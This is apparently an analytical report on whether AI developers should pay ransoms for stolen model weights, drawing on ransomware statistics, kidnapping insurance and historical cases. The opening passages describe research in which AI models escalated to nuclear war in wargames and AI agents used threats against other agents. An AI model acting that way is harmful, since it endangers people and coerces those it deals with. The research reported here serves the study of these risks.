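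Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to concede, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. In one game, Claude justified a sharp escalation by writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." This is close to Sechser's account of why weak states refuse the demands of strong ones. However, in some scenarios Payne told the models that a country could lose its allies by backing down, so they may have been acting on that information.

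The same caution applies to shifts in power. In every game built around such a shift, the models wrote about acting before the balance changed. In Powell's model, only the declining side has a reason to hurry, but the scenario gave the rising side one too, by telling it that its opportunity might not come again. These games are therefore weaker evidence about his condition than Tingley's experiment, even though their subject is much closer to war.

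GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with one, often after a sudden escalation that its opponents hadn't expected. Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it came with. If the effect is real, setting an ultimatum for an AI system is risky, since a model that has been cautious for weeks may behave quite differently in the last hour.

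Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. The countries were fictional and each game had a winner, so a model that treated the crisis as a game had little reason to concede. The software also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice through these accidents. Newer models have since replaced all three he tested and may behave differently, since those three differed so much from one another.

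### Whether models give in to threats

Threats also had limited success in more ordinary settings. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed some AI agents to use threats to get what they wanted from other agents. Across three kinds of task, this raised the rate at which the other agents agreed to requests by about 6 percentage points on average, less than persuasion or deception did. Some of that increase may have come from persistence, because the threatening agents could keep asking after a refusal and the agents in the comparison group couldn't.

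In another task, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Threats brought some gains, but more negotiations ended without a deal, which largely cancelled out those gains. Harsh attackers face the same trade-off in Ryan and colleagues' model of ransomware. A missed meeting is a small loss, though, and these agents might have yielded more often if they had had more to lose by refusing.

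How a model responds to a threat also depends on its instructions. Under one prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a model must always give in to highly effective threats and never to empty ones. In one example of an empty threat, a protester tells a manufacturer that he will stop watering his own houseplants unless it stops making a product.

A developer might want its AI negotiator to follow a rule like this, since the rule roughly follows from the formula (p − q)D for a single demand. The rule is less attractive if the developer faces many demands, because anyone who learns of it knows that a strong enough threat will work. A human negotiator's limits are hard to discover in advance, but if the AI negotiator runs on a model that anyone can use, a threatening actor could privately test thousands of threats on the same model and then make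 only the one that worked best.

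## Records of ransoms for data and for hostages

Tingley's students played for about $20, and Payne's models had nothing at stake. Companies facing ransom demands risk far more, and thousands of them have had to decide whether to pay. A company that pays to unlock its files can test the decryption key at once, but one that pays attackers not to release copied files can never fully check that they are keeping their promise. A developer that paid someone who had copied its model's weights would have the same problem.

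### How many victims pay

*Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report by the backup-software company Veeam, found that 19% of the extortion victims advised by its subsidiary Coveware paid a ransom in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share Coveware had recorded. Among victims whose data the attackers had stolen but not locked, 15% paid. The 19% includes these victims, so those with locked files must have paid more often. If half the cases involved theft alone, about 23% of the other victims would have paid.

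The rates were 23% and 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (2025). Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that they rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but that nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment.

Payments for silence have fallen further in attacks that use a flaw in one supplier's software to steal data from many companies at once. The gang Clop has run several such campaigns. About a quarter of the victims paid after the first, but payment later became the exception, according to Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026).

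Surveys give much higher rates. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, a security company's annual survey, 48% of organisations with locked data had paid, close to the average for the past four years. Part of the difference arises because this figure excludes victims whose data was copied but not locked. But 48% is still about twice the 23% estimated above. Coveware's advice to its clients may also have lowered their rate, since the company generally recommends not paying. Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments* warns that such figures describe different populations and are not directly comparable.

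Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives the company's earlier estimates as 62.8% in 2024 and 78.9% in 2022. It also reports that the number of payments stayed about the same in 2025 while attacks rose by 50%. That would lower the rate from 62.8% to only about 42%, so the reported fall to 28% may partly reflect how Chainalysis counts attacks.

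The lowest payment rate comes from public statements. Ransomnews examined more than 9,500 incidents since 2018 and found that the victim's decision was publicly known in only 1,748 of them, according to DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026). Of those 1,748 victims, 244 (14%) had paid. The share was just under 9% in the first eight months of 2026. But a victim that pays to keep an attack quiet has a reason not to announce the payment. If a quarter of the victims whose decision is unknown had also paid, the rate for the whole period would be 23%.

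| Record | Whom it counts | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | its own cases | 19% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | its cases of theft without locking | 15% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | an estimate for all victims | 28% |
| Sophos, 2026 | surveyed organisations with locked data | 48% |
| Ransomnews, January to August 2026 | victims whose decision is public | just under 9% |

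None of these figures measures how likely an AI developer is to pay a ransom for its weights. The 15% figure is the closest, but most of the victims it covers lost ordinary business records, and few are likely to have faced a loss comparable to the $100 million in the running example.

### How much they pay

Criminals' income has held up better than the payment rate. Banks and other financial firms reported about $2.4 billion in ransoms to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, in the nine years to 2021 and more than $2.1 billion in the next three (FinCEN, 2025). Reported ransoms peaked in 2023 at about $1.1 billion, 77% more than in 2022.

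Chainalysis counts $892 million in ransomware payments for 2024 and $820 million so far for 2025, which is 8% less. The company first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that the 2025 total may eventually pass $900 million, which would be slightly more than the 2024 total.

Total ransomware income has stayed fairly steady because victims who pay are paying more. The median payment recorded by Chainalysis rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Coveware's cases involve larger sums, with a median of $400,000 and an average of just over $1 million in the third quarter of 2026.

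Extortionists can get some of their largest payments by promising not to publish stolen data. The average payment Coveware recorded had reached $1.9 million in the second quarter, while the median was only $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the difference to a handful of very large payments for stolen data, many of them from leading law firms whose clients' records a group called Silent Ransom had threatened to publish. So most victims refuse to pay to keep their data private, but a few with especially damaging secrets pay a great deal. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, where the most profitable price was one that nine people in ten would refuse. A developer with a valuable model would probably be among the few victims who pay a great deal.

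Large companies often negotiate a discount. In a separate Sophos report on big organisations, just over half of those that disclosed both the first demand and their payment had paid less than demanded, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). One in five had paid more, which wouldn't happen in the simple models of haggling. Repeat demands or a price increase after a missed deadline could explain the higher payments.

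In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Meurs and colleagues used Dutch police records to study separately whether victims paid and how much. Victims with usable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. Data theft raised the sum paid more than fivefold and insurance nearly threefold, but neither had a clear effect on whether victims paid. Insured victims may have paid more because attackers found the policy while searching the network, or because companies with more to lose may be more likely to buy insurance.

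The developer's own copy of its weights works like a perfect backup, so the strongest reason in the Dutch data for paying a ransom doesn't apply to the developer.

### What happened to files that victims paid to delete

In February 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit and found data from victims who had paid for its deletion. LockBit had seemed a good test of whether reputation keeps criminals honest, because it was among the largest ransomware gangs, had operated for years under one name and depended on future victims' trust. Many lawyers and response companies had advised victims to pay because they thought the gang had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

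Coveware concludes that those victims had paid for something they never received. That is true of deletion, since the seized servers show that LockBit kept copies. The discovery is weaker evidence about q, the chance of a release after payment, because it doesn't show how many of those copies anyone later sold or published. Advisers had trusted the gang partly because paying victims' data rarely seemed to appear.

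The attack on Change Healthcare, which handles medical claims for much of the US health system, shows how a copy of stolen data can spread when the criminals involved quarrel. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, paid $22 million in bitcoin in 2024, and its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told the Senate that he had made the decision. The gang that received the money, ALPHV, had leased its software to the affiliate who carried out the attack. The affiliate complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept his share, and said he still had the data. ALPHV then shut down and posted a fake notice of a police seizure. In April, another group, RansomHub, demanded a second payment and posted samples of what looked like the same files.

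ALPHV could cheat because it was about to give up its name, and even an honest ALPHV could not have deleted its affiliate's copy.

In December 2024, a hacker stole data on tens of millions of students and teachers from PowerSchool, which sells record-keeping software to schools. The company paid a ransom, and its only assurance that the data was gone was a promise and a video that appeared to show someone deleting the files. In May 2025, school districts in the United States and Canada began to receive demands backed by data from the same theft. A 19-year-old student in Massachusetts pleaded guilty to the original extortion, but that left open who had sent the later demands. The video may still have been genuine, since deleting one copy doesn't affect the others.

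In June 2026, Klue, a company that held sales records for its business customers, told them that a group called Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete their stolen data. Klue had reportedly paid. Another group then posted what appeared to be the same data and demanded money. Veeam cites reports that someone had broken into Icarus's systems, so Icarus might have meant to keep its promise but been unable to.

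MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data after an attack in June. The gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site, where it names and exposes victims, to get ransoms from them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Similarly, a thief who stole an AI developer's model weights and promised it silence might still threaten customers whose data he had also taken, or a government worried about what the model could do.

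The payment itself can later be exposed. Coveware reports that Silent Ransom's internal chats, leaked in 2026, identified several victims that had paid to keep their breaches quiet. Attackers can also keep demanding money after being paid. A Coveware specialist told the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp about one victim who had paid eight times.

Paying for a decryption key doesn't always work either. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, an earlier edition of its report, reports that only 10% of organisations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data. But a victim who gets a bad key finds out quickly and can refuse to pay any more, whereas PowerSchool could believe for about five months that the files were gone.

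### What happened to victims who refused

In October 2026, hackers demanded about $50 million from GMO Internet Group, a Japanese company that rents online computers to currency traders, in return for deleting stolen customer data. GMO refused because payment would not guarantee deletion or rule out further misuse of the data, according to UA.News' *Hackers claim to have published GMO client data after ransom refusal*. This reasoning follows the (p − q)D rule, under which even a large possible loss is no reason to pay if q is close to p.

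The reports differ on the sum demanded. UA.News, citing *The Japan Times*, gives about ¥8 billion, or $51 million. Other reports give $50 million, which is the same demand after rounding and currency conversion. Only IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom* gives a much lower figure, saying that GMO rejected a demand for $1 million on 27 October. It also cites a TechCrunch timeline that puts the demand at about $50 million on 21 October. The hackers may have cut their demand by 98% in six days, or one of the figures may be wrong. None of the reports describes a cut, so the case is poor evidence about haggling.

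The hackers had threatened to publish customer data and to put ransomware on customers' own computers. Soon after the deadline at noon on 27 October, they published what they said was customer data and threatened to release more every day. The leak site went offline early the next morning, though GMO warned that others might replace it. The hackers apparently never carried out the ransomware threat, according to TechRadar's *Japanese internet giant GMO tells customers to shut down and disconnect PCs* (2026).

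The second threat may have been a bluff, but GMO had told customers to back up their files, disconnect their computers and unplug them before the deadline, which could have defeated a real attack. TechRadar also bases its conclusion on the absence of ransomware from customer servers, which isn't direct evidence about home computers. Publishing the files was the easier threat to carry out, because the hackers already had them, out of GMO's reach.

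Other victims that refused to pay in 2026 also had their data published. Stadler Rail, a Swiss train maker, rejected a demand for about $12.3 million, and the gang Everest leaked 201 gigabytes of its data. The Berlin state government refused to pay 30 bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million, and more than 5 terabytes of its data were published. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) also cites Manchester Airports Group, which reportedly declined to pay after a breach exposed data on about 8.7 million customers.

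These cases suggest that p is high when a known gang has promised to publish, but the refusals became news partly because the data appeared. A victim that ignored a demand and heard nothing more would have little reason to announce it.

GMO had other losses after it refused, but it would probably have borne much of them even if it had paid. It promised ¥5,000 (about $30) to every user and further compensation to those who lost money, and its shares had their biggest fall since 2011. The Straits Times' *Currency trading platform rocked by Japan hack and US$50m ransom* reports that the shares fell the day before the deadline, so investors were reacting to the attack and not to the publication. A developer should likewise exclude from D any damage that the theft has already done.

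### Why insured hostages usually come home

A kidnapper who takes a ransom and frees the hostage can't demand more money for that hostage's release, and whoever paid can see within hours whether he has kept his word. *Kidnap* (2019), by the economist Anja Shortland, describes the business that has developed around these facts. Companies that send staff to dangerous places can buy kidnap insurance, most of it from a small group of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The insurers pay for professional negotiators, and by Shortland's account well over nine in ten insured hostages come home after a ransom.

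The insurers' main problem is keeping ransoms from rising. When one family quickly pays a large sum, local kidnappers learn to ask the next family for more. An insurer with many customers in the region bears the cost of those higher ransoms, so it has reason to prevent overpayment. The policy normally reimburses the ransom only after it is paid, so the employer or family must first raise the cash and can truthfully say it is short of money. Customers must also keep the insurance secret, because a kidnapper who knew of it would ask for more.

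Negotiators then make a low offer and raise it slowly, in shrinking steps. If they start at $100,000 and add $40,000, then $20,000, then $10,000, halving the increase each time, the offers approach $180,000 but never pass it. The kidnapper can see that holding out for another month will bring him very little, and he has guards to pay and a captive to feed and hide. A quick agreement would suggest that the family had more money. Shortland finds that slow bargaining can protect the hostage as well as the insurer, because a kidnapper has less reason to keep the captive for a second payment if he believes there is no money left.

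The system works less well when the payer is in a hurry. Somali pirates held ships and cargo as well as crews, and an idle ship costs its owner money every day. Ransoms rose from a few hundred thousand dollars in the mid-2000s to around $5 million by 2011. That fits the bargaining models, in which the less patient side gets worse terms.

Kidnappers who target cryptocurrency owners skip much of this bargaining. Chainalysis estimates that thieves took about $30 million in violent attacks on them in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026). Kidnappings accounted for 53% of the money lost, and home invasions made up 37% of incidents. In a home invasion, the thieves can force a transfer on the spot and leave, so nobody has to trust a promise. Chainalysis notes that kidnappings take more planning and expose the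 attackers for longer.

Data insurers could copy some of these methods, such as slow offers and secret policies, but not the way kidnap insurers learn whom to trust. After a kidnapping, the insurer knows whether the group released its captive, and its negotiators can use this knowledge in the next case. After a payment for deletion, the insurer has no such record. A thief can also store a stolen model on a disc for years for almost nothing, while every extra week with a hostage costs a kidnapper money and increases his risk of arrest.

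### Do concessions cause more kidnappings?

Even when paying frees a hostage, it may encourage kidnappers to take another. The US and British governments refuse to pay terrorists for this reason, while several governments in continental Europe have reportedly paid or helped others to pay.

In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions, then used a statistical model to identify when the rate of kidnapping changed. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period from 1978, the estimate was 26% to 57%.

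New America, a think tank in Washington, compared countries in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). Its researchers collected data on more than 1,100 Westerners whom terrorists, militants or pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 25% of Americans. The researchers found no evidence that refusing concessions had made Americans or Britons less likely to be kidnapped.

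Both results can be right. Suppose kidnappers seize Westerners without knowing their nationality, and one captive in ten is American. If only the United States refuses to pay, kidnappers' average income per captive falls by about a tenth. Kidnapping might then become slightly less common for American, French and German travellers equally, but the refusal would harm the American hostages. A comparison between countries would show no protection from refusing, even though ransoms were encouraging kidnappers everywhere.

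Both studies also have weaknesses. Concessions and kidnappings may rise together because an armed group has taken control of territory, where it can hold captives safely and drive a harder bargain. Brandt, George and Sandler's estimate of the effect of ransoms could then include some of the effect of the group's strength. New America's comparison doesn't adjust for how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places. Some groups may also have killed Americans for political reasons that a ransom would not have overcome, so the difference between 81% and 25% probably overstates what a change of policy would achieve.

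The evidence on whether payment frees hostages is stronger than the evidence on how many new kidnappings it causes. Paying a ransom for model weights would also encourage other thieves, but the developer would be much less sure of getting what it paid for than someone paying to free a hostage. That makes the case for refusing to pay stronger than it is with a hostage, although a model able to help with a biological attack could put many more lives at risk.

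### Payments and betrayals that nobody counts

Leak sites are the easiest source of data on extortion, but they mostly list victims who haven't paid. Comparitech, which tracks these sites, counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, of which victims had confirmed only 247. Some gangs give victims time to pay before naming them. One gang, N0n, posts a victim's industry and country about a week before its name, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026). In November, N0n made 180 claims but named only 124 victims. Some of the other 56 may have paid, although their deadlines may just not have passed yet.

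Totals from FinCEN and Chainalysis also miss payments. FinCEN counts only what financial firms recognise and report, and Chainalysis can count a payment only after linking a cryptocurrency address to a gang. Both are more likely to miss a payment to an unknown thief than one to a famous gang.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell protection or help to victims. Veeam sells backups and advises victims not to pay, so a low payment rate supports its advice. Sophos's survey describes a lack of defences that Sophos sells. These commercial interests don't make the figures wrong, and Veeam states that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. But outsiders can't check which victims are missing from the data. Companies that hire a negotiator may be more inclined to pay than those that ignore the demand, or less inclined because they are better informed. Kidnap insurers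 and negotiators have a similar interest in high release rates, and kidnap insurance policies require secrecy.

Records of broken promises have a different gap, because betrayals can stay hidden. The public learned of LockBit's stored files because police seized its servers, and of Silent Ransom's customers because someone leaked its chats. Suppose 1,000 victims pay for silence and journalists later find 20 betrayals. The visible failure rate is 2%, but if only one betrayal in ten comes to light, the true rate is 20%. The public record would look the same whether the true rate was 2% or 20%.

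A developer whose thief had quietly sold the weights to a government might likewise count its payment as a success.

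## Cases of stolen weapons, nuclear material and AI code

A company that recovers a stolen drum of uranium can weigh the contents to check that nothing is missing, but a company that pays a thief to delete a stolen file has no comparable way to check that every copy is gone. Both kinds of theft have happened, and investigators and journalists have described several in enough detail to compare what the thief held and demanded, what each side could check and how the case ended.

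### Uranium from a fuel plant

On Monday 29 January 1979, the manager of General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter and a sample of uranium powder at his office door. The writer claimed to have two five-gallon cans of the plant's low-enriched uranium and demanded $100,000 in cash by Thursday. The cans and their contents weighed about 145 pounds (66 kg) in total, according to *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote for other nuclear plants.

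The NRC's *IE Investigation Report No. 70-1113/79-04* (1979) describes threats that grew in stages. If the money didn't arrive, the writer would first send samples to newspaper editors, senators and leaders of anti-nuclear groups. If he still wasn't paid, he would scatter one can of powder through a large American city. He would then demand another $100,000 and, if he didn't get it, scatter the second can through another city.

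The first threat was the easiest to believe, because mailing samples would have carried little risk for the thief and badly embarrassed the company. Scattering the powder would have exposed him to far heavier punishment. Low-enriched uranium can't make a bomb and is only weakly radioactive, so the main damage would probably have been panic and the cost of cleaning up. But the company would have found the second threat more believable if he had just carried out the first.

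The manager could check the claim within hours because the letter gave the cans' serial numbers. He confirmed that the numbers were genuine and that the cans were not in their assigned places. *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* (Hendry, 1980) reports that General Electric had noticed the loss and begun an internal investigation before the letter reached management. Hendry worked for General Electric and had a reason to defend its record, but the NRC's inspectors also concluded that the accounting system had identified the missing cans as it should.

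On Thursday, the day of the deadline, the FBI arrested a temporary employee of one of the plant's contractors and recovered the uranium. The thief could no longer carry out the threat once the cans were back in the plant.

The deadline helped General Electric. The thief had promised to do nothing before Thursday, so the FBI had more than three days to find him, and the company lost very little by waiting. A developer whose weights had been stolen would also gain time from a deadline, but it couldn't be sure that the thief would wait until then before selling a copy to someone else.

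The NRC worried about imitators even though this thief got nothing, and a payment would have given it more reason to worry. Its *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979), sent out the day after the arrest, warned that the event "could possibly provoke similar behavior" and advised other plants to take extra care.

### Missiles the CIA tried to buy back

During the 1980s, the CIA supplied Afghan rebels with more than 2,000 Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, the agency began trying to buy back the leftover missiles because it feared that someone would use them against airliners. Like a developer facing a thief, the CIA was offering money to keep a dangerous thing away from other buyers. This was not extortion, however, because the owners had received the missiles as gifts and weren't threatening anyone.

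In *Ghost Wars* (2004), the journalist Steve Coll puts the usual price at $80,000 to $150,000 a missile, roughly two to four times what a new one had cost the US government. According to press reports at the time, a first $10 million had achieved little by 1993, and the CIA asked for another $55 million, enough for 550 missiles at $100,000 each. Coll reports that about 600 were still missing in 1996.

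Each purchase was easy to check because a CIA officer or a middleman could read the serial number and take the missile away. The seller could then no longer fire or resell it, so q in the formula (p − q)D was zero for that missile.

Buying some of the missiles also removed some of the danger. If each of 600 missiles had a 1% chance of reaching someone who would fire it at an airliner, the CIA could expect six such cases. Buying half the missiles would cut that to three. Buying half the copies of a model's weights would reduce the danger much less, because anyone with one of the remaining copies could make more.

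However, the CIA's offers showed every owner what a Stinger was worth to the United States, and an owner with several could sell one and hold out for a higher price for the rest. Some owners didn't want to sell. The Taliban had about 50 Stingers, by Coll's account, and in 1997 they turned down an American offer because they thought they might need the missiles against Iran. A foreign government that has stolen a model for its own use would probably turn down an offer too.

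Time helped the CIA, because a Stinger's batteries deteriorate, whereas stolen weights lose value only as other developers catch up.

### Nuclear designs on a family's computers

Someone who buys a Stinger missile knows that the seller no longer has it. The Swiss government tried to be equally certain about computer files, and it had more control over them than a developer is ever likely to have over a stolen copy.

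Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco worked with the network that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan used to sell nuclear technology to Libya and other countries. Investigators found designs for nuclear weapons on the family's computers. The Tinners never publicly demanded anything in return for the designs, but the Swiss government still had to decide what to do with the files.

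In November 2007, the Swiss government ordered the designs destroyed. Pascal Couchepin, the Swiss president, announced the decision the following May and said it had kept the designs from terrorists and from states that had no right to them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency supervised the work. The authorities had the computers and could watch the destruction themselves, so nobody had to rely on a thief's log or video.

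Even so, the government later disclosed that officials had found more copies in the federal prosecutors' archives. Staff had probably copied the files for a case and forgotten about them, not hidden them as leverage. The Khan network may also have held copies outside Switzerland, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, warned that it might already have sold the designs. The destruction left fewer places the designs could leak from, but it didn't show that every copy was gone.

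It also destroyed evidence, and members of the Swiss parliament criticised the government for interfering with a criminal case. The Tinners eventually reached a settlement with prosecutors that didn't send them back to prison. A developer would face a smaller version of the same choice if police found a thief's disc. Wiping it at once would remove one dangerous copy, but the disc might contain the only record of when the thief made other copies and who received them.

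### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States. It released some of the tools for free to prove it had them. The terms were poor for buyers because losing bidders would not get their money back, and the group offered to release the rest to everyone for a million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million.

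The auction raised almost nothing, and in April 2017 the group published a large set of tools for free. Microsoft had already released a fix for the most dangerous flaw, but many computers still lacked it in May, when attackers used one of the tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

The Shadow Brokers published the tools even though this ended any chance of selling them. Their motives remain unknown, though many analysts suspected a foreign intelligence service was behind the group. A developer that estimated p from the likely profits of a sale would have put it far too low.

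American intelligence officers then tried to buy the stolen tools back, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Spies, Seeking to Retrieve Cyberweapons, Paid Russian Peddling Trump Secrets* (2018). After months of secret negotiations, they delivered $100,000 in a suitcase to a Berlin hotel room in September 2017, as the first instalment of a $1 million payment to a Russian who had offered NSA tools and compromising material about President Trump. American officials told the newspaper they had made clear that they didn't want the material about Trump. The Russian supplied that material, some of it possibly fabricated, instead of the tools.

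Dawn (2018) reported that a CIA spokesman, Dean Boyd, called the claim that the agency had lost $100,000 in this way "patently false". He mentioned only the CIA, while the original newspaper report referred more broadly to American spies. That report cited American and European officials, the Russian himself and messages that its reporters had read. Both accounts could be accurate if another agency supplied the money, but Boyd may have meant to deny the whole story. The Russian's connection to the Shadow Brokers is also uncertain.

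If the payment did take place, it can't have been meant to keep all the tools secret, because many were already public. The NSA was still trying to work out exactly what it had lost. Unlike paying for silence, buying files from someone with access to the stolen collection would have helped the agency even if he kept a copy, because it would have learned which tools an enemy might use next. The agency could check whether any tool it received was real by comparing it with its own version, but it couldn't tell whether the Russian was holding others back.

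Paying in instalments limited the agency's potential loss. If a list of the stolen tools had been worth $10 million to the agency, paying the whole $1 million in advance would have made sense only if the Russian had at least a 10% chance of being genuine. With $100,000 in advance and the rest on delivery, a chance of about 1.1% would have been enough. But a buyer who will pay on such a small chance also attracts impostors. In the model by Fang and colleagues, posing as a hacker can be profitable for someone who never intends to deliver. The Russian may have invented his documents, in which case $100,000 was a good return.

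A developer could pay a thief in instalments for a list of what he had taken. Instalments are harder to use when the developer is paying him not to share a file, because there is no delivery to show when the final payment is due.

### A demand that Nvidia change its products

Nvidia designs the chips that most leading AI models run on. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have copied about a terabyte of the company's files, and it published some of them. The group's first main demand was that Nvidia remove a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. It then added a second, that Nvidia publish the source code of its graphics drivers, the software that lets a computer use the cards. The group threatened to release files describing the design of Nvidia's recent chips if the company did not comply by Friday 4 March.

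Lapsus$ could easily have checked whether Nvidia complied by downloading a new driver, measuring how fast the card mined, and reading the published code. Nvidia had no similar way to check that Lapsus$ had destroyed the files. Nvidia also couldn't have taken back its source code once others had copied it, while the group could have returned the next month with a new demand.

Nvidia didn't meet the deadline. The published material exposed the login details of more than 70,000 employee accounts, and criminals used two of Nvidia's stolen signing certificates to make malicious software look legitimate. The full set of chip designs doesn't appear to have been published. Later in March, London police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21, and in 2023 a jury found that two teenagers had taken part in Lapsus$ attacks. It isn't clear whether the group was bluffing about the chip designs, lost interest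 or stopped because of the police.

Within eight months, Nvidia had done part of what the group wanted. In May it published the source code for part of its Linux driver, and in October it released a driver without the mining limiter. There is good reason to doubt that it was giving in. Linux users had asked for open drivers for years, and the limiter had lost its purpose in September, when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining. But an outsider who knew only the demands and the later products might have concluded that the threat had worked. It is therefore hard to tell whether a change in a company's conduct is a concession, and a developer that gave in secretly could present the change as an ordinary business decision.

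### Mistral's source code

TeamPCP advertised Mistral's files in May 2026 as about 450 repositories (collections of source code and related documents) totalling around five gigabytes. They supposedly covered the training, testing and running of Mistral's models. The reports mention source code but not the weights of Mistral's leading models, which would normally take up far more space. Some repository names suggested links to other companies, such as "pfizer-rfp-2025", which may refer to a tender involving the drug company Pfizer, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*.

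TeamPCP wanted $25,000 and promised to sell to only one buyer. It invited Mistral to be that buyer and threatened to release all the files for free if nobody paid within a week, TechRadar reported. Mistral would have had to trust the group to delete the files, and a rival would have had to trust it not to sell them again, because neither could have checked.

Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* points out that the original advertisement contained no samples or technical proof. Instead, the group told buyers to confirm its identity through its earlier attacks. A Mistral spokesperson later said the attackers had supplied an extract from one repository, which contained code for managing customers and billing. This supports the claim that they had some of Mistral's code, but it doesn't confirm that they had the other 449 repositories.

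Mistral acknowledged the intrusion but played down the loss. It reported in its security notice that the incident involved one developer's device and had not affected its global infrastructure (Mistral, 2026). It told journalists that the files did not come from its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research systems were safe. Mistral was in the best position to know what had been taken, but it also had an interest in reassuring its customers.

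The low price fits Mistral's account but isn't proof of it, since thieves also accept little when they are in a hurry or there are few buyers. TeamPCP later asked $50,000 for about 3,800 repositories from the code-storage site GitHub, according to a headline carried in DCOD's *TeamPCP : Google infiltre le gang et sabote ses cyberattaques* (2026). That is about $13 a repository, compared with $56 for Mistral's. At such prices, the group probably didn't expect anyone to build a rival AI company with the code.

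If a release would have cost Mistral $1 million, the simple rule of paying less than (p − q)D would have justified a $25,000 payment that lowered the chance of a release by more than 2.5 percentage points. A small ransom can therefore seem worth paying even when the victim barely trusts the thief's promise. The reasons to refuse are mostly the later consequences of paying, such as repeat demands, encouragement to other thieves and the legal risk of paying criminals.

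It isn't clear whether Mistral or anyone else paid, or whether TeamPCP carried out its threat when the week ran out. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that an advertisement headed "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September, and that Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Amir noticed that repository names in the new advertisement matched those from May.

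The September seller may have been a member of TeamPCP or an earlier buyer selling a copy he had kept. Someone may instead have downloaded the files after a free release and tried to pass them off as newly stolen. A fraudster may even have copied the names from the May advertisement without having the files. Only the first explanation would suggest a broken promise, and only if someone had paid for that promise. We therefore can't tell from the September sale whether TeamPCP would have honoured a deal with Mistral.

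In KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), Google researcher Austin Larsen described TeamPCP as "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator" but a community of individuals with one central figure. Members of several extortion groups talked every day on the same chat server, and a promise from one of them would not have bound the others.

The group was also bad at making money from its thefts. It made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from extortion, by Larsen's estimate in Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). To earn more, it gave other criminals access to its stolen data in return for a share of their ransoms. One of them, ShinyHunters, used the data for its own extortion, kept all the money and publicly broke with TeamPCP. Like a victim dealing with an extortionist, TeamPCP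 had no way to make ShinyHunters keep its side of the deal once it had shared a copy of the data.

Larsen's employer had meanwhile placed an undercover analyst in the group's private chat of about a dozen members, and the analyst could reach the server where the group stored stolen login details. DCOD reports that one of the suspects had also backed up stolen data to a personal Google Drive account. Nobody has said publicly whether Mistral's code was in either place, but a promise from this group to delete it would have had to cover any such copies, including some that the person making the promise might not have known about.

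Google used what the analyst found to warn Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, which could cancel the stolen login details. That removed much of the login details' value without any payment. No one can cancel stolen source code or model weights this way.

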